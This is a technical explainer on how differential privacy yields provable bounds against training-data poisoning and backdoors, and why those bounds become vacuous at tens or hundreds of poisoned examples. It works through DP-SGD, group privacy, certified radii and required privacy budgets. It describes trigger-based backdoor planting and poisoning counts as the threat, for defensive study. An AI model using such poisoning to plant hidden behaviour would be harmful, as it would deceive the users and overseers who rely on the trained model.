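# Why data poisoning guarantees derived from differential privacy become vacuous at realistic attack sizes

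## How a privacy guarantee becomes a poisoning guarantee

In data poisoning, an attacker adds, removes or alters training examples to make the finished model behave as the attacker wishes. A randomised algorithm has differential privacy (DP) if changing any single record in its data shifts the probability of every possible outcome by at most a stated amount. The definition covers malicious records as well as honest ones, so the limit on what one person's data can reveal also limits what one planted example can do. That limit can be tight for a single planted example, but it loosens with each additional one. At the attack sizes researchers have demonstrated, the guarantee still holds but may not rule out any outcome.

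*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a paper on provable defences, cites Han and colleagues (2022), who planted a backdoor in lane-detection systems for cars. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds images with a particular visual pattern (the trigger) to the training set and gives them false labels. The trained model then returns the false answer whenever the trigger appears. The same paper cites Zhu and colleagues (2019) for the finding that an attacker who controls 1% of the training data can make a model misclassify a chosen target. In a training set of a million examples, 1% is 10,000 examples. The DP guarantee depends on the number of training examples the attacker controls, called the poison count, k, rather than the fraction.

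### What the attacker knows and can do

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the informal link between privacy and poisoning into theorems that assume a strong attacker. This attacker knows the entire clean training set and the training algorithm, including the distribution of the algorithm's random noise but not the noise values themselves. The attacker can make at most k changes, each of which may alter an example's features or label, insert a new example or delete an existing one, with no restriction on what the examples contain. A bound that holds against this attacker also holds against any weaker one, such as someone who edits web pages without knowing what else is in the training set.

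*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) restricts the attacker further, with separate limits on the number of corrupted examples, the change to each example's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. A plain DP guarantee limits only the number of corrupted examples, so it is no stronger when the poisons look almost like clean data.

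### The definition of differential privacy

Write M for a randomised training algorithm and M(D) for the random model it produces from dataset D. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. When both are 0, the output doesn't depend on the data, so privacy is perfect but the output is useless.

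The definition applies to poisoning because S can be any set of models, including all models that contain the attacker's backdoor. Suppose that training on clean data yields such a model with probability 1%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one record can raise that probability to at most 1.11%, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. With ε = 1, the limit is 2.7%. With ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so an event with a chance of 1 in 20,000 could become almost certain without violating the guarantee. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a survey and practical guide, analysts usually choose ε below 1 for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners accept values up to 10.

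The additive term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the multiplicative rule. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend a δ far below 1/n for a dataset of n records. In the worst case, an algorithm could expose each record with probability δ, so a δ this small keeps the expected number of exposed records, δn, well under one.

### How DP-SGD meets the definition

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss on that example fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. A gradient can be any length, so a single unusual example can move the parameters a long way. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the procedure to prevent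 this.

1. The algorithm samples a batch at random. In the version that most proofs assume, each example enters the batch independently with some probability q. An example that stays out of the batch has no direct influence on that step.
2. It computes the gradient of each example separately and clips it. A gradient longer than a threshold C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. If a poison produces a gradient fifty times as long as C, the algorithm divides it by fifty.
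3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier. It then divides by the batch size and updates the model. Clipping caps the pull of one example, and the noise masks a pull of that size.
4. An accounting procedure adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, since the same example may enter many batches.

For the last step, the simplest rule is to sum the ε's and δ's of the individual steps, which is valid but gives a very loose bound. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a run on one million examples with batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1. A modern accountant, which tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss, gives ε = 0.59 for one pass over the data, with δ at one in a million. For a hundred passes it gives ε = 4.62 at the same δ, and an older accounting method gives 4.95. Summing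 a hundred passes at 0.59 gives 59. The three figures for a hundred passes describe the same training run and differ only in how tight the proof is.

Any computation that uses the finished model without going back to the training data, such as making a prediction, keeps the same guarantee.

Ertan and van Dijk (2026) observe in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations shuffle the dataset and cut it into fixed batches, because this is faster, yet report the ε that independent sampling would give. Shuffling has weaker provable privacy, so a poisoning guarantee computed from the reported ε is also stronger than can be proved.

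### What counts as one change

"Differ in one record" has two common readings, and the choice between them changes a poisoning guarantee by a factor of two.

Under add/remove adjacency, two datasets are adjacent if one is the other with a single record inserted or deleted. Under replacement adjacency, they have the same size and differ in the contents of one record. An attacker who changes the label of one training photograph therefore makes one change under replacement but two under add/remove, deleting the original record and inserting the altered one. Inserting a new photograph is one change under add/remove. Replacement adjacency doesn't directly allow insertions, but if the algorithm accepts empty records, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) treats an insertion as replacing an empty record, with the same ε and δ.

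A defender cannot double the guarantee against altered examples simply by switching to replacement adjacency. Inserting an example moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. Replacing one can move the sum by 2C, because a gradient of length C can become one of the same length that points the opposite way. As Ertan and van Dijk note, the noise then has to be twice as large for the same privacy. The same ε is therefore a stronger guarantee under replacement adjacency, roughly twice as strong according to Ponomareva and colleagues.

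Poisoning guarantees differ in which changes to the dataset they cover. Rose and Oprea let the attacker alter examples but not insert or delete them. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats each combination of additions and removals as a separate case, which gives provably stronger results than a single count of all changes. Ma and colleagues write only that neighbouring datasets "differ by one item", although their attacker may alter, add or delete items. Their theorems hold whether that difference is an altered item or an added or deleted one, as long as k counts the same kind of change that ε is defined for.

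### From one example to k

Ma and colleagues start from a cost function C, which assigns each possible model a number for how far it is from what the attacker wants. (This C has nothing to do with the clipping threshold.) For the moment the cost is never negative, and 0 means complete success. It could be the squared distance between the model's parameters and a set of parameters the attacker prefers. It could also be the model's average loss on inputs to which the attacker has attached false labels, so that a low cost means the model has learned the falsehoods. Since training is random, the attacker cannot choose a model. The attacker can only choose a dataset, and so tries to minimise the expected cost

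J(D) = E[C(M(D))],

where the average runs over the randomness of training.

The one-example lemma comes next. Suppose that the algorithm is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, and that the poisoned dataset differs from the clean one by a single change. Pick any threshold a and look at the models whose cost exceeds a, in other words those in which the attack has missed its target by more than a. These models form a set, so the definition of DP applies to them:

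Pr[cost > a on clean data] ≤ e^ε · Pr[cost > a on poisoned data].

This holds for every threshold. The expected value of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over all thresholds from 0 upwards, of the probability that the quantity exceeds the threshold. Integrating both sides therefore gives J(clean) ≤ e^ε · J(poisoned), or

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(clean).

A single change can cut the attacker's expected cost by a factor of e^ε and no more.

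For k changes, imagine that the attacker makes them one at a time. This produces a chain of datasets from the clean one to the fully poisoned one, in which each is a neighbour of the one before. The lemma applies at every link, and the factors multiply:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

The proof does not depend on the type of model, the form of the poisons or how the attacker finds them. To be this general, it has to assume the worst case at every step, where each new poison can contribute the full factor e^ε on top of all the earlier ones.

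Some attackers only want to do damage. Ma and colleagues model these attackers with a cost that is never positive, such as the negative of the model's average loss on a set of test inputs. The inequality becomes J(poisoned) ≥ e^(kε) · J(clean), so k changes can multiply the expected loss by at most e^(kε). With ε = 0.1 and k = 24, that is a factor of about 11.

A corollary turns the theorem round and asks how many changes an attacker needs. To cut the expected cost to 1/τ of its clean value, the attacker has to make at least

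k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

changes, rounded up to a whole number. Take ε = 0.1 and a tenfold cut. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.303, division by 0.1 gives 23.03, and the attacker needs at least 24 changes. With 23 the expected cost is still at least 10.03% of its clean value, just short of the goal. If the ε refers to add/remove adjacency, those 24 changes could be 24 inserted examples, or only 12 altered ones.

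The corollary shows that a tenfold cut requires at least 24 changes, but an attacker may well need more. It does not show that any attack achieves the cut with 24, and the attacks in Ma and colleagues' experiments fell short of what the bound permits.

### An average cost and a single prediction

The bound on J limits an average over the random training runs and often, when the cost is a mean loss, over the attacker's list of inputs as well. The operator of a spam filter might find this useful, since it limits how badly the filter can do overall. It is less useful to someone who cares about one particular email, because the average loss over a thousand emails can stay nearly constant while the answer on that one flips.

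A pointwise certificate is a proof that the prediction on one given test input cannot change under any poisoning of at most k examples. The largest k for which the proof works is the certified radius of that input. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) uses DP to prove such guarantees. Rose and Oprea describe it as extending the work of Ma and colleagues from global accuracy to individual instances.

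DP yields such certificates by a short argument. Suppose that, for a test photograph of a road sign, 60% of training runs on the available data produce a model that answers "stop", 20% produce one that answers "yield", and the rest produce models that give other labels. The definition of DP covers any set of models, so it applies to the set that answers "stop" and to the set that answers "yield". After k changes to the training data, the probability of "stop" is still at least 0.6 · e^(−kε), and the probability of "yield" is at most 0.2 · e^(kε). As long as the lower limit for "stop" exceeds the upper limit for "yield", "stop" remains the most likely answer. The other labels share the last 20%, so none of them can overtake "stop" either.

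Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, worked this out for models that many devices train jointly. With δ = 0 their condition allows every k smaller than

K = (1/2ε) · ln(p₁/p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up. For the road sign at ε = 0.1, K is 5.49, and the certified radius is 5. The 2 in the denominator is there because the poisons can push the leader down and the runner-up up at the same time.

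In this argument, "prediction" means the label with the highest average probability over all the random training runs. The certificate protects that label, but a single trained model can output a different one. In the road-sign example, 40% of trained models output something other than "stop" even without an attacker, and the certificate doesn't change that. Anyone who wants to rely on the certificate has to estimate the probabilities, typically by training many times.

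In exchange, the user can apply the certificate without having the clean data, which the bound on J doesn't readily allow. Using that bound requires knowing J(clean), the cost on untampered data, and a victim of poisoning doesn't have that data. If the user's dataset already contains up to five changes, the clean dataset is within five changes of it, so the certificate guarantees that the clean dataset would have led to the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because an incorrect label can also be certified.

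It also applies to only one input. A photograph of the same sign with a sticker on it is a different input with its own probabilities and radius. This matters for backdoor attacks, where the attacker poisons the training data and later adds the trigger to the test input. Rose and Oprea therefore build certificates that cover changes to the training set and the test input together, as does *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks*.

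Xie and colleagues found that stronger privacy, meaning a smaller ε, always strengthened the bound on the attacker's cost but helped certified predictions only up to a point. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model's predictions less confident and lowers the ratio p₁/p₂. Past some level of noise, the radius shrinks.

### When a bound is vacuous

A bound is vacuous when it is true but rules out no outcome of interest. The simplest example is "the probability of failure is at most 1." Both guarantees can become vacuous, and we can calculate the point at which each one does.

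The guarantee on the average cost becomes vacuous most clearly for algorithms with a positive δ, which include every algorithm that relies on Gaussian noise, as DP-SGD does. Ma and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for this case, which also assumes that the cost never exceeds some maximum. Each change to the data now subtracts a little from the lower bound as well as shrinking it. With a maximum cost of 1, an expected cost on clean data of 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound after 85 changes is still positive, but only about 0.000007. At 86 changes the formula turns negative, so the theorem guarantees only that the cost is at least 0, which was already assumed. From that point on, the theorem doesn't rule out complete success for the attacker.

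With δ = 0 the bound never reaches zero, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage of the stricter privacy definition, but the advantage is small in practice. After the same 86 changes, the pure-ε bound guarantees only that the attacker's cost stays above 1/5,400 of its clean value. If the attacker needs to reduce the cost only to a hundredth of its clean value, the bound is already vacuous at 47 changes. The definition of vacuous refers to outcomes of interest because whether a bound on the cost excludes anything depends on how low the cost must go for the attack to count as a success.

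In the road sign example, the pointwise certificate becomes vacuous when ε is raised to 1. After two changes, the upper limit on the probability of "yield" is 0.2 · e², or about 1.48, which is no constraint because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The lower limit for "stop" has dropped to 0.08, so "yield" could become the leading label. The certified radius is zero because the limits already overlap after one change. Xie and colleagues describe the extreme form of this failure. Their condition requires the leading label's probability to exceed a quantity that grows exponentially with ε, and once that quantity passes 1, no model can meet the condition.

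## How the bound weakens as poisons are added

Group privacy is the guarantee an algorithm gives for k examples changed together when its stated budget covers only one. Every version of it uses the chain of one-change steps from Ma and colleagues' theorem. Researchers measure privacy in several ways, and their choice affects how fast the guarantee weakens along the chain and how much of that weakening is an artefact of the proof.

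### Pure and approximate privacy

Under pure DP, where δ = 0, the factors of e^ε multiply along the chain, so an ε-private algorithm is kε-private for groups of k records.

With a positive δ, each new change also multiplies the allowances left by the earlier ones. Write p₀ for the probability of an outcome on clean data and p_k for its probability after k changes. The first change gives p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ. The second gives

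p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

After k changes the bracket holds k terms, 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). This is a geometric series, and its sum gives the group guarantee

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ_k, with δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) states this formula for k replaced records and applies it to poisoning. Xie and colleagues use the same formula. A simpler but looser version replaces the fraction with k · e^(kε). *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) quotes this version from a tutorial by Vadhan.

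Once δ_k reaches 1, the inequality allows any outcome to have any probability, even if that outcome was impossible on clean data. For δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 0.1, the condition δ_k ≥ 1 becomes e^(0.1k) ≥ 1 + 100,000 · (e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 10,518. Since ln(10,518) ≈ 9.26, k must be at least 92.6, so the bound is vacuous from 93 poisons on. It is vacuous from 13 poisons at ε = 1 and from 3 at ε = 8. With Vadhan's version, the three counts drop to 73, 10 and 2.

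| ε | Group δ reaches 1, for δ = 10⁻⁵ | Group δ reaches 1, for δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Sharpest bound reaches 1, for δ = 10⁻⁵ | An outcome with clean probability 1% may exceed 50%, for δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 692 | 1,843 | 1,245 | 382 |
| 0.1 | 93 | 208 | 172 | 40 |
| 1 | 13 | 24 | 23 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The 93 in the table is close to the 86 changes at which Ma and colleagues' bound on the attacker's cost became vacuous at the same budget. The numbers differ because the expected cost on clean data in their example was half the maximum. At the full maximum, their formula would also give 93.

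The table includes the fourth column because the standard formula doesn't use everything an (ε, δ) pair guarantees. The definition of DP applies to an outcome and also to its opposite. If the attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and one more change can't push the probability of failure below e^(−ε) · (1 − p − δ). This limit is weaker than the standard one when p is small, but it is stronger once p gets near one half, because it stops p from growing by a constant factor all the way to 1. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove a general group theorem that amounts here to applying the tighter limit at every step, and they show that in general it can't be improved. For ε = 0.1 and 93 changes, it caps the probability of a previously impossible outcome at 76%, and the cap reaches 100% only at 172 changes.

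The usual statement that the guarantee is gone at 93 poisons is true of the formula, but it slightly understates what the privacy pair guarantees. The difference has little practical value, since a guarantee only that the attack fails at least 24% of the time is of little use to a defender. The last column better shows when the problem begins. An outcome with a 1% probability on clean data may become more likely than not after 40 poisons at ε = 0.1, 4 at ε = 1, or one at ε = 8.

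### Rényi, concentrated and Gaussian privacy

Modern privacy accounting rarely works with a single (ε, δ) pair. It often uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q, by averaging a power of their ratio:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The order α is a number above 1. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes where the ratio is large. As α approaches infinity, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the quantity pure DP bounds. An algorithm satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi DP if the divergence of order α is at most ε for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

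Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves that if α is at least 2^(c+1), an (α, ε) guarantee for one change becomes an (α/2^c, 3^c · ε) guarantee for a group of 2^c changes. Here c is the number of doublings, not the group size. For 8 poisons, c is 3, so the loss grows from ε to 27ε. Mistakenly setting c to 8 would give 6,561ε. For k poisons, the order falls from α to α/k and the loss grows as k^1.58.

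The proof handles two changes at a time. Rényi divergence obeys only a weak form of the triangle inequality, in which the order halves and the divergence from the first dataset to the third can exceed the sum of the two steps. For an order of at least 4, the divergence across both steps is at most 2.5ε, which Mironov rounds up to 3ε. Repeating the argument gives the power of 3.

The falling order matters as much as the growing loss. A Rényi guarantee of order α and loss ε limits an outcome's probability under poisoning to (e^ε · p₀)^((α−1)/α), where p₀ is its probability under clean training. At order 2 the exponent is one half, so even with zero loss, a probability of 1% could rise to 10%. To bound the effect of 256 poisons this way, the analyst has to start from a guarantee of order 512 or higher.

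Zero-concentrated DP avoids the problem by requiring D_α ≤ ρ · α for every order α above 1, with a single parameter ρ. Bun and Steinke (2016) show in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that k changes increase ρ to k²ρ. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), in an earlier paper also called *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, had a nearly tight version of this result that held only for sufficiently small groups.

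Bun and Steinke's proof adds one change at a time. Suppose that k − 1 changes cost (k − 1)²ρ. Their version of the triangle inequality bounds the divergence over k changes by

kα/(kα − 1) · D_β(first k − 1 changes) + D_(kα)(last change), with β = (kα − 1)/(k − 1).

The first term is then at most k(k − 1)ρα, because the two factors of kα − 1 cancel. The second is at most kρα. Their sum is at most k²ρα, as claimed.

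The quadratic growth of ρ is consistent with the linear growth of ε in pure DP, because the two parameters are on different scales. A pure ε guarantee implies ρ = ε²/2, so when k poisons raise ε to kε, ρ rises to k²ε²/2.

Gaussian DP expresses the same thing with a parameter μ, under which telling two training runs apart is no easier than telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by μ. Dong, Roth and Su show that k changes turn μ into kμ. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the guarantee for an attacker's chosen outcome is

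p_k ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ).

For μ = 0.1 and an outcome with a clean probability of 1%, the limit on its probability is 1.3% after one poison, 9% after ten and 99.6% after fifty, and it never quite reaches 100%. Dong, Roth and Su describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline, μ = 3 as basically not private and μ = 6 as giving almost no guarantee. An algorithm with μ = 0.1 for a single poison reaches these four levels at 5, 10, 30 and 60 poisons.

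| Privacy measure | Guarantee for one change | Guarantee for k changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pure DP | ε | kε |
| Approximate DP | (ε, δ) | (kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)) |
| Rényi DP | (α, ε) | (α/k, 3^c · ε), for k = 2^c and α ≥ 2k |
| Zero-concentrated DP | ρ | k²ρ |
| Gaussian DP | μ | kμ |

Adding Gaussian noise to a number is a good test of these formulas because its exact behaviour is known. If one record can move the number by 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then μ = 1/σ and ρ = 1/(2σ²). A group of k records can move the number by k, so kμ and k²ρ are both exact. Mironov's general formula overestimates the loss. For 8 changes, starting at order 16, it gives 216/σ² at order 2, while the true value is 64/σ².

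The last two measures also have no δ that can pass 1, but their bounds still become vacuous. Bun and Steinke convert ρ into an (ε, δ) guarantee with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)). With σ = 10 and 93 changes, δ can stay at 10⁻⁵, but ε is about 88. The multiplier e^ε is then about 10³⁸, so the bound, though formally valid, excludes nothing an attacker would care about.

### Exponential decay and a linear budget

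For 250 poisons at ε = 1, the factor e^(−kε) in Ma and colleagues' bound is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The bound then guarantees only that the attacker's cost is at least some positive amount too small to measure in any experiment.

The bound decays exponentially in k when ε stays fixed. A defender, however, usually fixes how much damage is tolerable, τ, and needs to find how many poisons a given ε covers. Ma and colleagues' corollary gives that number as (ln τ)/ε. Because it is proportional to 1/ε, protection against many poisons doesn't need an exponentially small budget.

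Reducing ε by a factor of ten lets the bound cover ten times as many poisons. It limits the fall in the attacker's cost to a factor of ten for up to 23 poisons at ε = 0.1, and for up to 230 at ε = 0.01. With the 250 poisons above, the bound lets the cost fall by a factor of 10¹⁰⁹ at ε = 1, but making ε a thousand times smaller would keep the cost at 78% of its clean value or higher. It may not be possible to train a useful model at ε = 0.001.

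Tolerating much more damage lets a defender cover only a few dozen more poisons. At ε = 0.1, accepting a hundredfold cut instead of a tenfold one raises the count only from 23 to 46, because the bound is exponential in the number of poisons and the count therefore depends on the logarithm of τ.

Approximate DP follows nearly the same rule. According to Bun and Steinke, an (ε, δ) guarantee becomes vacuous at a group size on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε. In the table, cutting ε from 1 to 0.1 raises the count from 13 to 93, which is about sevenfold rather than tenfold because δ stays the same. Even at ε = 0, the δ terms for k poisons add up to kδ, so this formula cannot cover more than 1/δ poisons at any ε.

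Lowering δ also helps, and it takes fairly little extra noise. Going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ more than doubles the count at ε = 0.1, from 93 to 208. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, which Mironov quotes, the noise required at a fixed ε grows with the square root of ln(1.25/δ), so this change needs only about 41% more noise. Using that extra noise to lower ε instead would raise the count to 126.

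### Whether the decay comes from a loose proof

A very simple algorithm shows that no proof using only ε can replace e^(kε) with a milder factor, such as one that levels off, even though the worst-case assumption behind the chain argument sounds pessimistic.

The algorithm counts the records in a dataset and adds Laplace noise with density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one record moves the centre of the output distribution by 1, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the algorithm is ε-private. Suppose the clean dataset has n records and an attacker adds k more to push the published count above n.

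On clean data the noise is equally likely to fall on either side, so the attacker fails half the time. On poisoned data the published value is centred at n + k, so it is n or less only if the noise is −k or lower, which has probability ½ · e^(−kε). The poisons therefore cut the probability of failure by a factor of exactly e^(kε). If the attacker's cost is 1 for failure and 0 for success, Ma and colleagues' inequality holds with equality for every k.

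With ε = 1 and 250 added records, the attack on this counter actually fails with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No stronger guarantee can follow from ε = 1 alone, because it would be false for this counter.

The example shows that the factor cannot be improved, but the bound can still be tightened slightly for outcomes with mid-range probabilities. Suppose an outcome has a clean probability of 30% and the total loss kε is 1. Treating the algorithm as 1-private for the whole group allows the probability to rise to 74%. Splitting the same loss into four steps of 0.25 and applying the tighter limit at each step lowers the cap to 69%. Dong, Roth and Su show that as the steps get smaller, this sharper bound converges to the bound for two shifted Laplace distributions, and four steps already bring it to within 0.005. The chain argument is therefore loose by a few percentage points here. No further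 improvement is possible, because the noisy count has exactly these Laplace distributions.

The growth of δ isn't just an artefact either. For example, an algorithm can publish the noisy count of each item present in a dataset, provided that count passes a threshold. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a threshold of about 109 makes the algorithm (ε, δ)-private, because an item with a single record then appears with probability at most 10⁻⁵. An attacker who plants 110 records of a new item raises its probability of being published from exactly 0 to 54%. That is not many more poisons than the 86 at which the sharpest possible bound first passes one half.

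Bun and Steinke note that a family of private algorithms depends on this breakdown of group privacy. These algorithms can be accurate on small datasets because approximate DP stops protecting groups above a certain size. Pure and zero-concentrated DP protect groups of every size to some degree, and Bun and Steinke use that protection to prove that accurate answers under these definitions need more data. For a statistician, some loss of group protection is desirable, because a model that no group of examples could influence would learn nothing.

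### Why facts about the mechanism can help

ε-privacy alone doesn't rule out an algorithm as easy to manipulate as the counter, though some ε-private algorithms are harder to manipulate.

Consider an algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question about the dataset, such as whether it contains any record from a certain country, and gives the true answer with probability 73% and the false one with probability 27%. The ratio of those probabilities is e, so the algorithm is 1-private. A single planted record can change the true answer from no to yes, which raises the probability of "yes" from 27% to 73%. Adding another 249 poisons leaves it at 73%, while the group formula would allow it to come within about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ of certainty. An analyst who knows how the algorithm works can therefore certify the one-poison bound for any number of poisons.

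Each poison record moves the counter's centre by another full unit, whereas in the yes-or-no algorithm the first poison has the full effect and later ones add nothing. The parameter ε describes the effect of the first poison but not how much a second one adds.

Knowing the mechanism exactly doesn't guarantee a slower decay. Gaussian noise, for example, protects better than Laplace noise against a few poisons but worse against many. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 10 and the attacker again tries to push a count above its clean value. After 5 poisons, the attack still fails 31% of the time against Gaussian noise and 25% of the time against Laplace noise. From 17 poisons onwards, it fails less often against Gaussian noise, and at 50 it fails with probability about 3 in 10 million against Gaussian noise and 4 in 10,000 against Laplace noise. This happens because the tails of a Gaussian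 thin out faster than any exponential.

Some of the weakening is avoidable because it comes from the choice of privacy parameters. Gaussian noise with σ = 10 satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, one of which is ε = 0.341 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose an outcome has a 1% probability on clean data. After 14 poisons, the group formula applied to that pair gives a vacuous upper limit of more than 100%. With a smaller ε and a larger δ from the same curve, the formula limits the probability to about 21%, and the exact Gaussian calculation gives 18%. Most of the looseness therefore comes from using a pair chosen for one record to bound the effect of fourteen. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* builds its certificates from the whole curve for this reason.

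The group formula ignores DP-SGD's random sampling. When each example enters a batch at random, most of the k poisons are absent from most batches. Ganesh uses an exact analysis that tracks how many are likely to appear together, an idea that *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) had outlined. The group formula can also fail in software. It needs a tiny δ for a single example to reach a reasonable δ for the group, and Ganesh reports that for a run of 2,000 rounds, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for any group of nine or more. This was due to a rounding problem.

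Exact accounting can stop δ from exploding, but it can't make ε grow more slowly than in proportion to k. Ganesh plots k times the single-example ε as a lower bound on the true group value at the same δ. Ganesh also shows that the analysis is exact for a simple worst case, in which every poison has a full-length gradient in the same direction and every clean example has a zero gradient. The saturation seen in the yes-or-no algorithm doesn't occur in this case.

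That worst case assumes an observer who sees the model after every step. In a poisoning attack only the finished model matters, so the true limit may be lower. For losses that are linear in the parameters, *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* reports an example in which the usual analysis proves ε = 0.806 for one record and an analysis of the final model alone proves 0.291, both at δ = 10⁻⁶. The example doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, whose losses aren't linear.

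Experiments give a rough estimate of how far the proven ε exceeds the algorithm's true ε. Jagielski and colleagues plant k poisons, train many models with and without them, and measure how many times more often a chosen outcome occurs in one group than in the other. The logarithm of that ratio, divided by k, is a lower bound on the true ε, because a smaller ε would contradict group privacy. On standard image benchmarks, with certain natural settings of DP-SGD, their lower bounds came within about a factor of ten of the proven ε. Earlier theory had already made the proven ε more than a thousand times smaller than the naive analysis gave, and Jagielski and colleagues conclude that gains on that scale are no longer available. The number of poisons covered is inversely proportional to ε, so a tenfold reduction in ε would multiply that number by about ten.

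## The privacy budget needed to certify against tens or hundreds of poisons

A defender can also fix the number of poisons and find the largest privacy budget at which a given prediction is certain to survive them. That budget depends on how often training produces the prediction when nobody attacks, and this frequency is hard to prove.

### From a group guarantee to a condition on one prediction

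Suppose that a fraction p of training runs produce a model that gives a certain test input the same label, where p is more than one half. Count every other answer as a failure, so a run fails with probability 1 − p. Under pure DP, k changes can raise that probability to at most e^(kε) · (1 − p). While this stays below one half, the original label keeps its majority. Taking logarithms gives the condition

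kε < ln(0.5/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.99, the failure probability must increase fifty-fold to reach one half. The number of poisons the certificate covers is therefore ln 50 ≈ 3.91 divided by ε, rounded down, which gives 39 at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 1 and none at ε = 8.

No better condition of this form can follow from ε alone, because thresholding the noisy counter from the previous section gives a label that can reach the limit exactly.

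Xie and colleagues' condition, which bounds the leading label and the runner-up separately, is weaker here. If the runner-up holds the remaining 1%, the condition allows kε only up to 2.30. It does better when the leading label has a slim majority and the rest is split among several labels. For the earlier road sign, with 60% for "stop" and 20% for "yield", it certifies against five poisons at ε = 0.1, while the majority condition certifies against two. Both conditions are valid, so a defender can use whichever certifies against more poisons.

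Under Gaussian DP, the group bound from the previous section keeps the probability of failure below one half exactly when

kμ < Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the normal quantile of p, the point below which a fraction p of a standard Gaussian lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) explains that the same expression appears in work on attacks that alter the test input. In that setting the defender adds Gaussian noise to the input, and the size of the attacker's change divided by the standard deviation of the noise replaces kμ.

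### The required budgets

The table inverts both conditions. Each entry is the approximate value below which the one-poison budget has to stay.

| Share of runs giving the winning label (p) | Budget | 10 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ε | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.0064 |
| 0.9 | μ | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.0051 |
| 0.99 | ε | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | μ | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0093 |
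| 0.999 | ε | 0.62 | 0.062 | 0.025 |
| 0.999 | μ | 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.012 |

The ε rows assume δ = 0, but a small δ barely changes them at these budgets. For 250 poisons and p = 0.99, allowing δ = 10⁻⁵ lowers the limit on ε from 0.0156 to 0.0154. The choice of adjacency matters more. If ε is defined for adding or removing an example, 250 altered examples count as 500 changes, and every entry in the last column halves.

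Making a prediction more reliable increases the permitted privacy budget only modestly. Going from p = 0.9 to p = 0.999 makes failures a hundred times rarer but raises the permitted ε by a factor of only 3.9 and the permitted μ by a factor of 2.4. The table also treats p as fixed while the budget shrinks. In practice, a smaller budget means more noise in training, which tends to lower p, so a defender cannot count on keeping the same p.

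These budgets are far smaller than the ones people normally use. Ponomareva and colleagues put the upper end of what deep learning practitioners accept at ε = 10, which is more than 600 times the ε that 250 poisons require at p = 0.99. At ε = 10, the guarantee covers even a single poison only if fewer than one training run in 44,000 gives a different label. Many values below 1 are also too large, since a hundred poisons require an ε well below 0.1.

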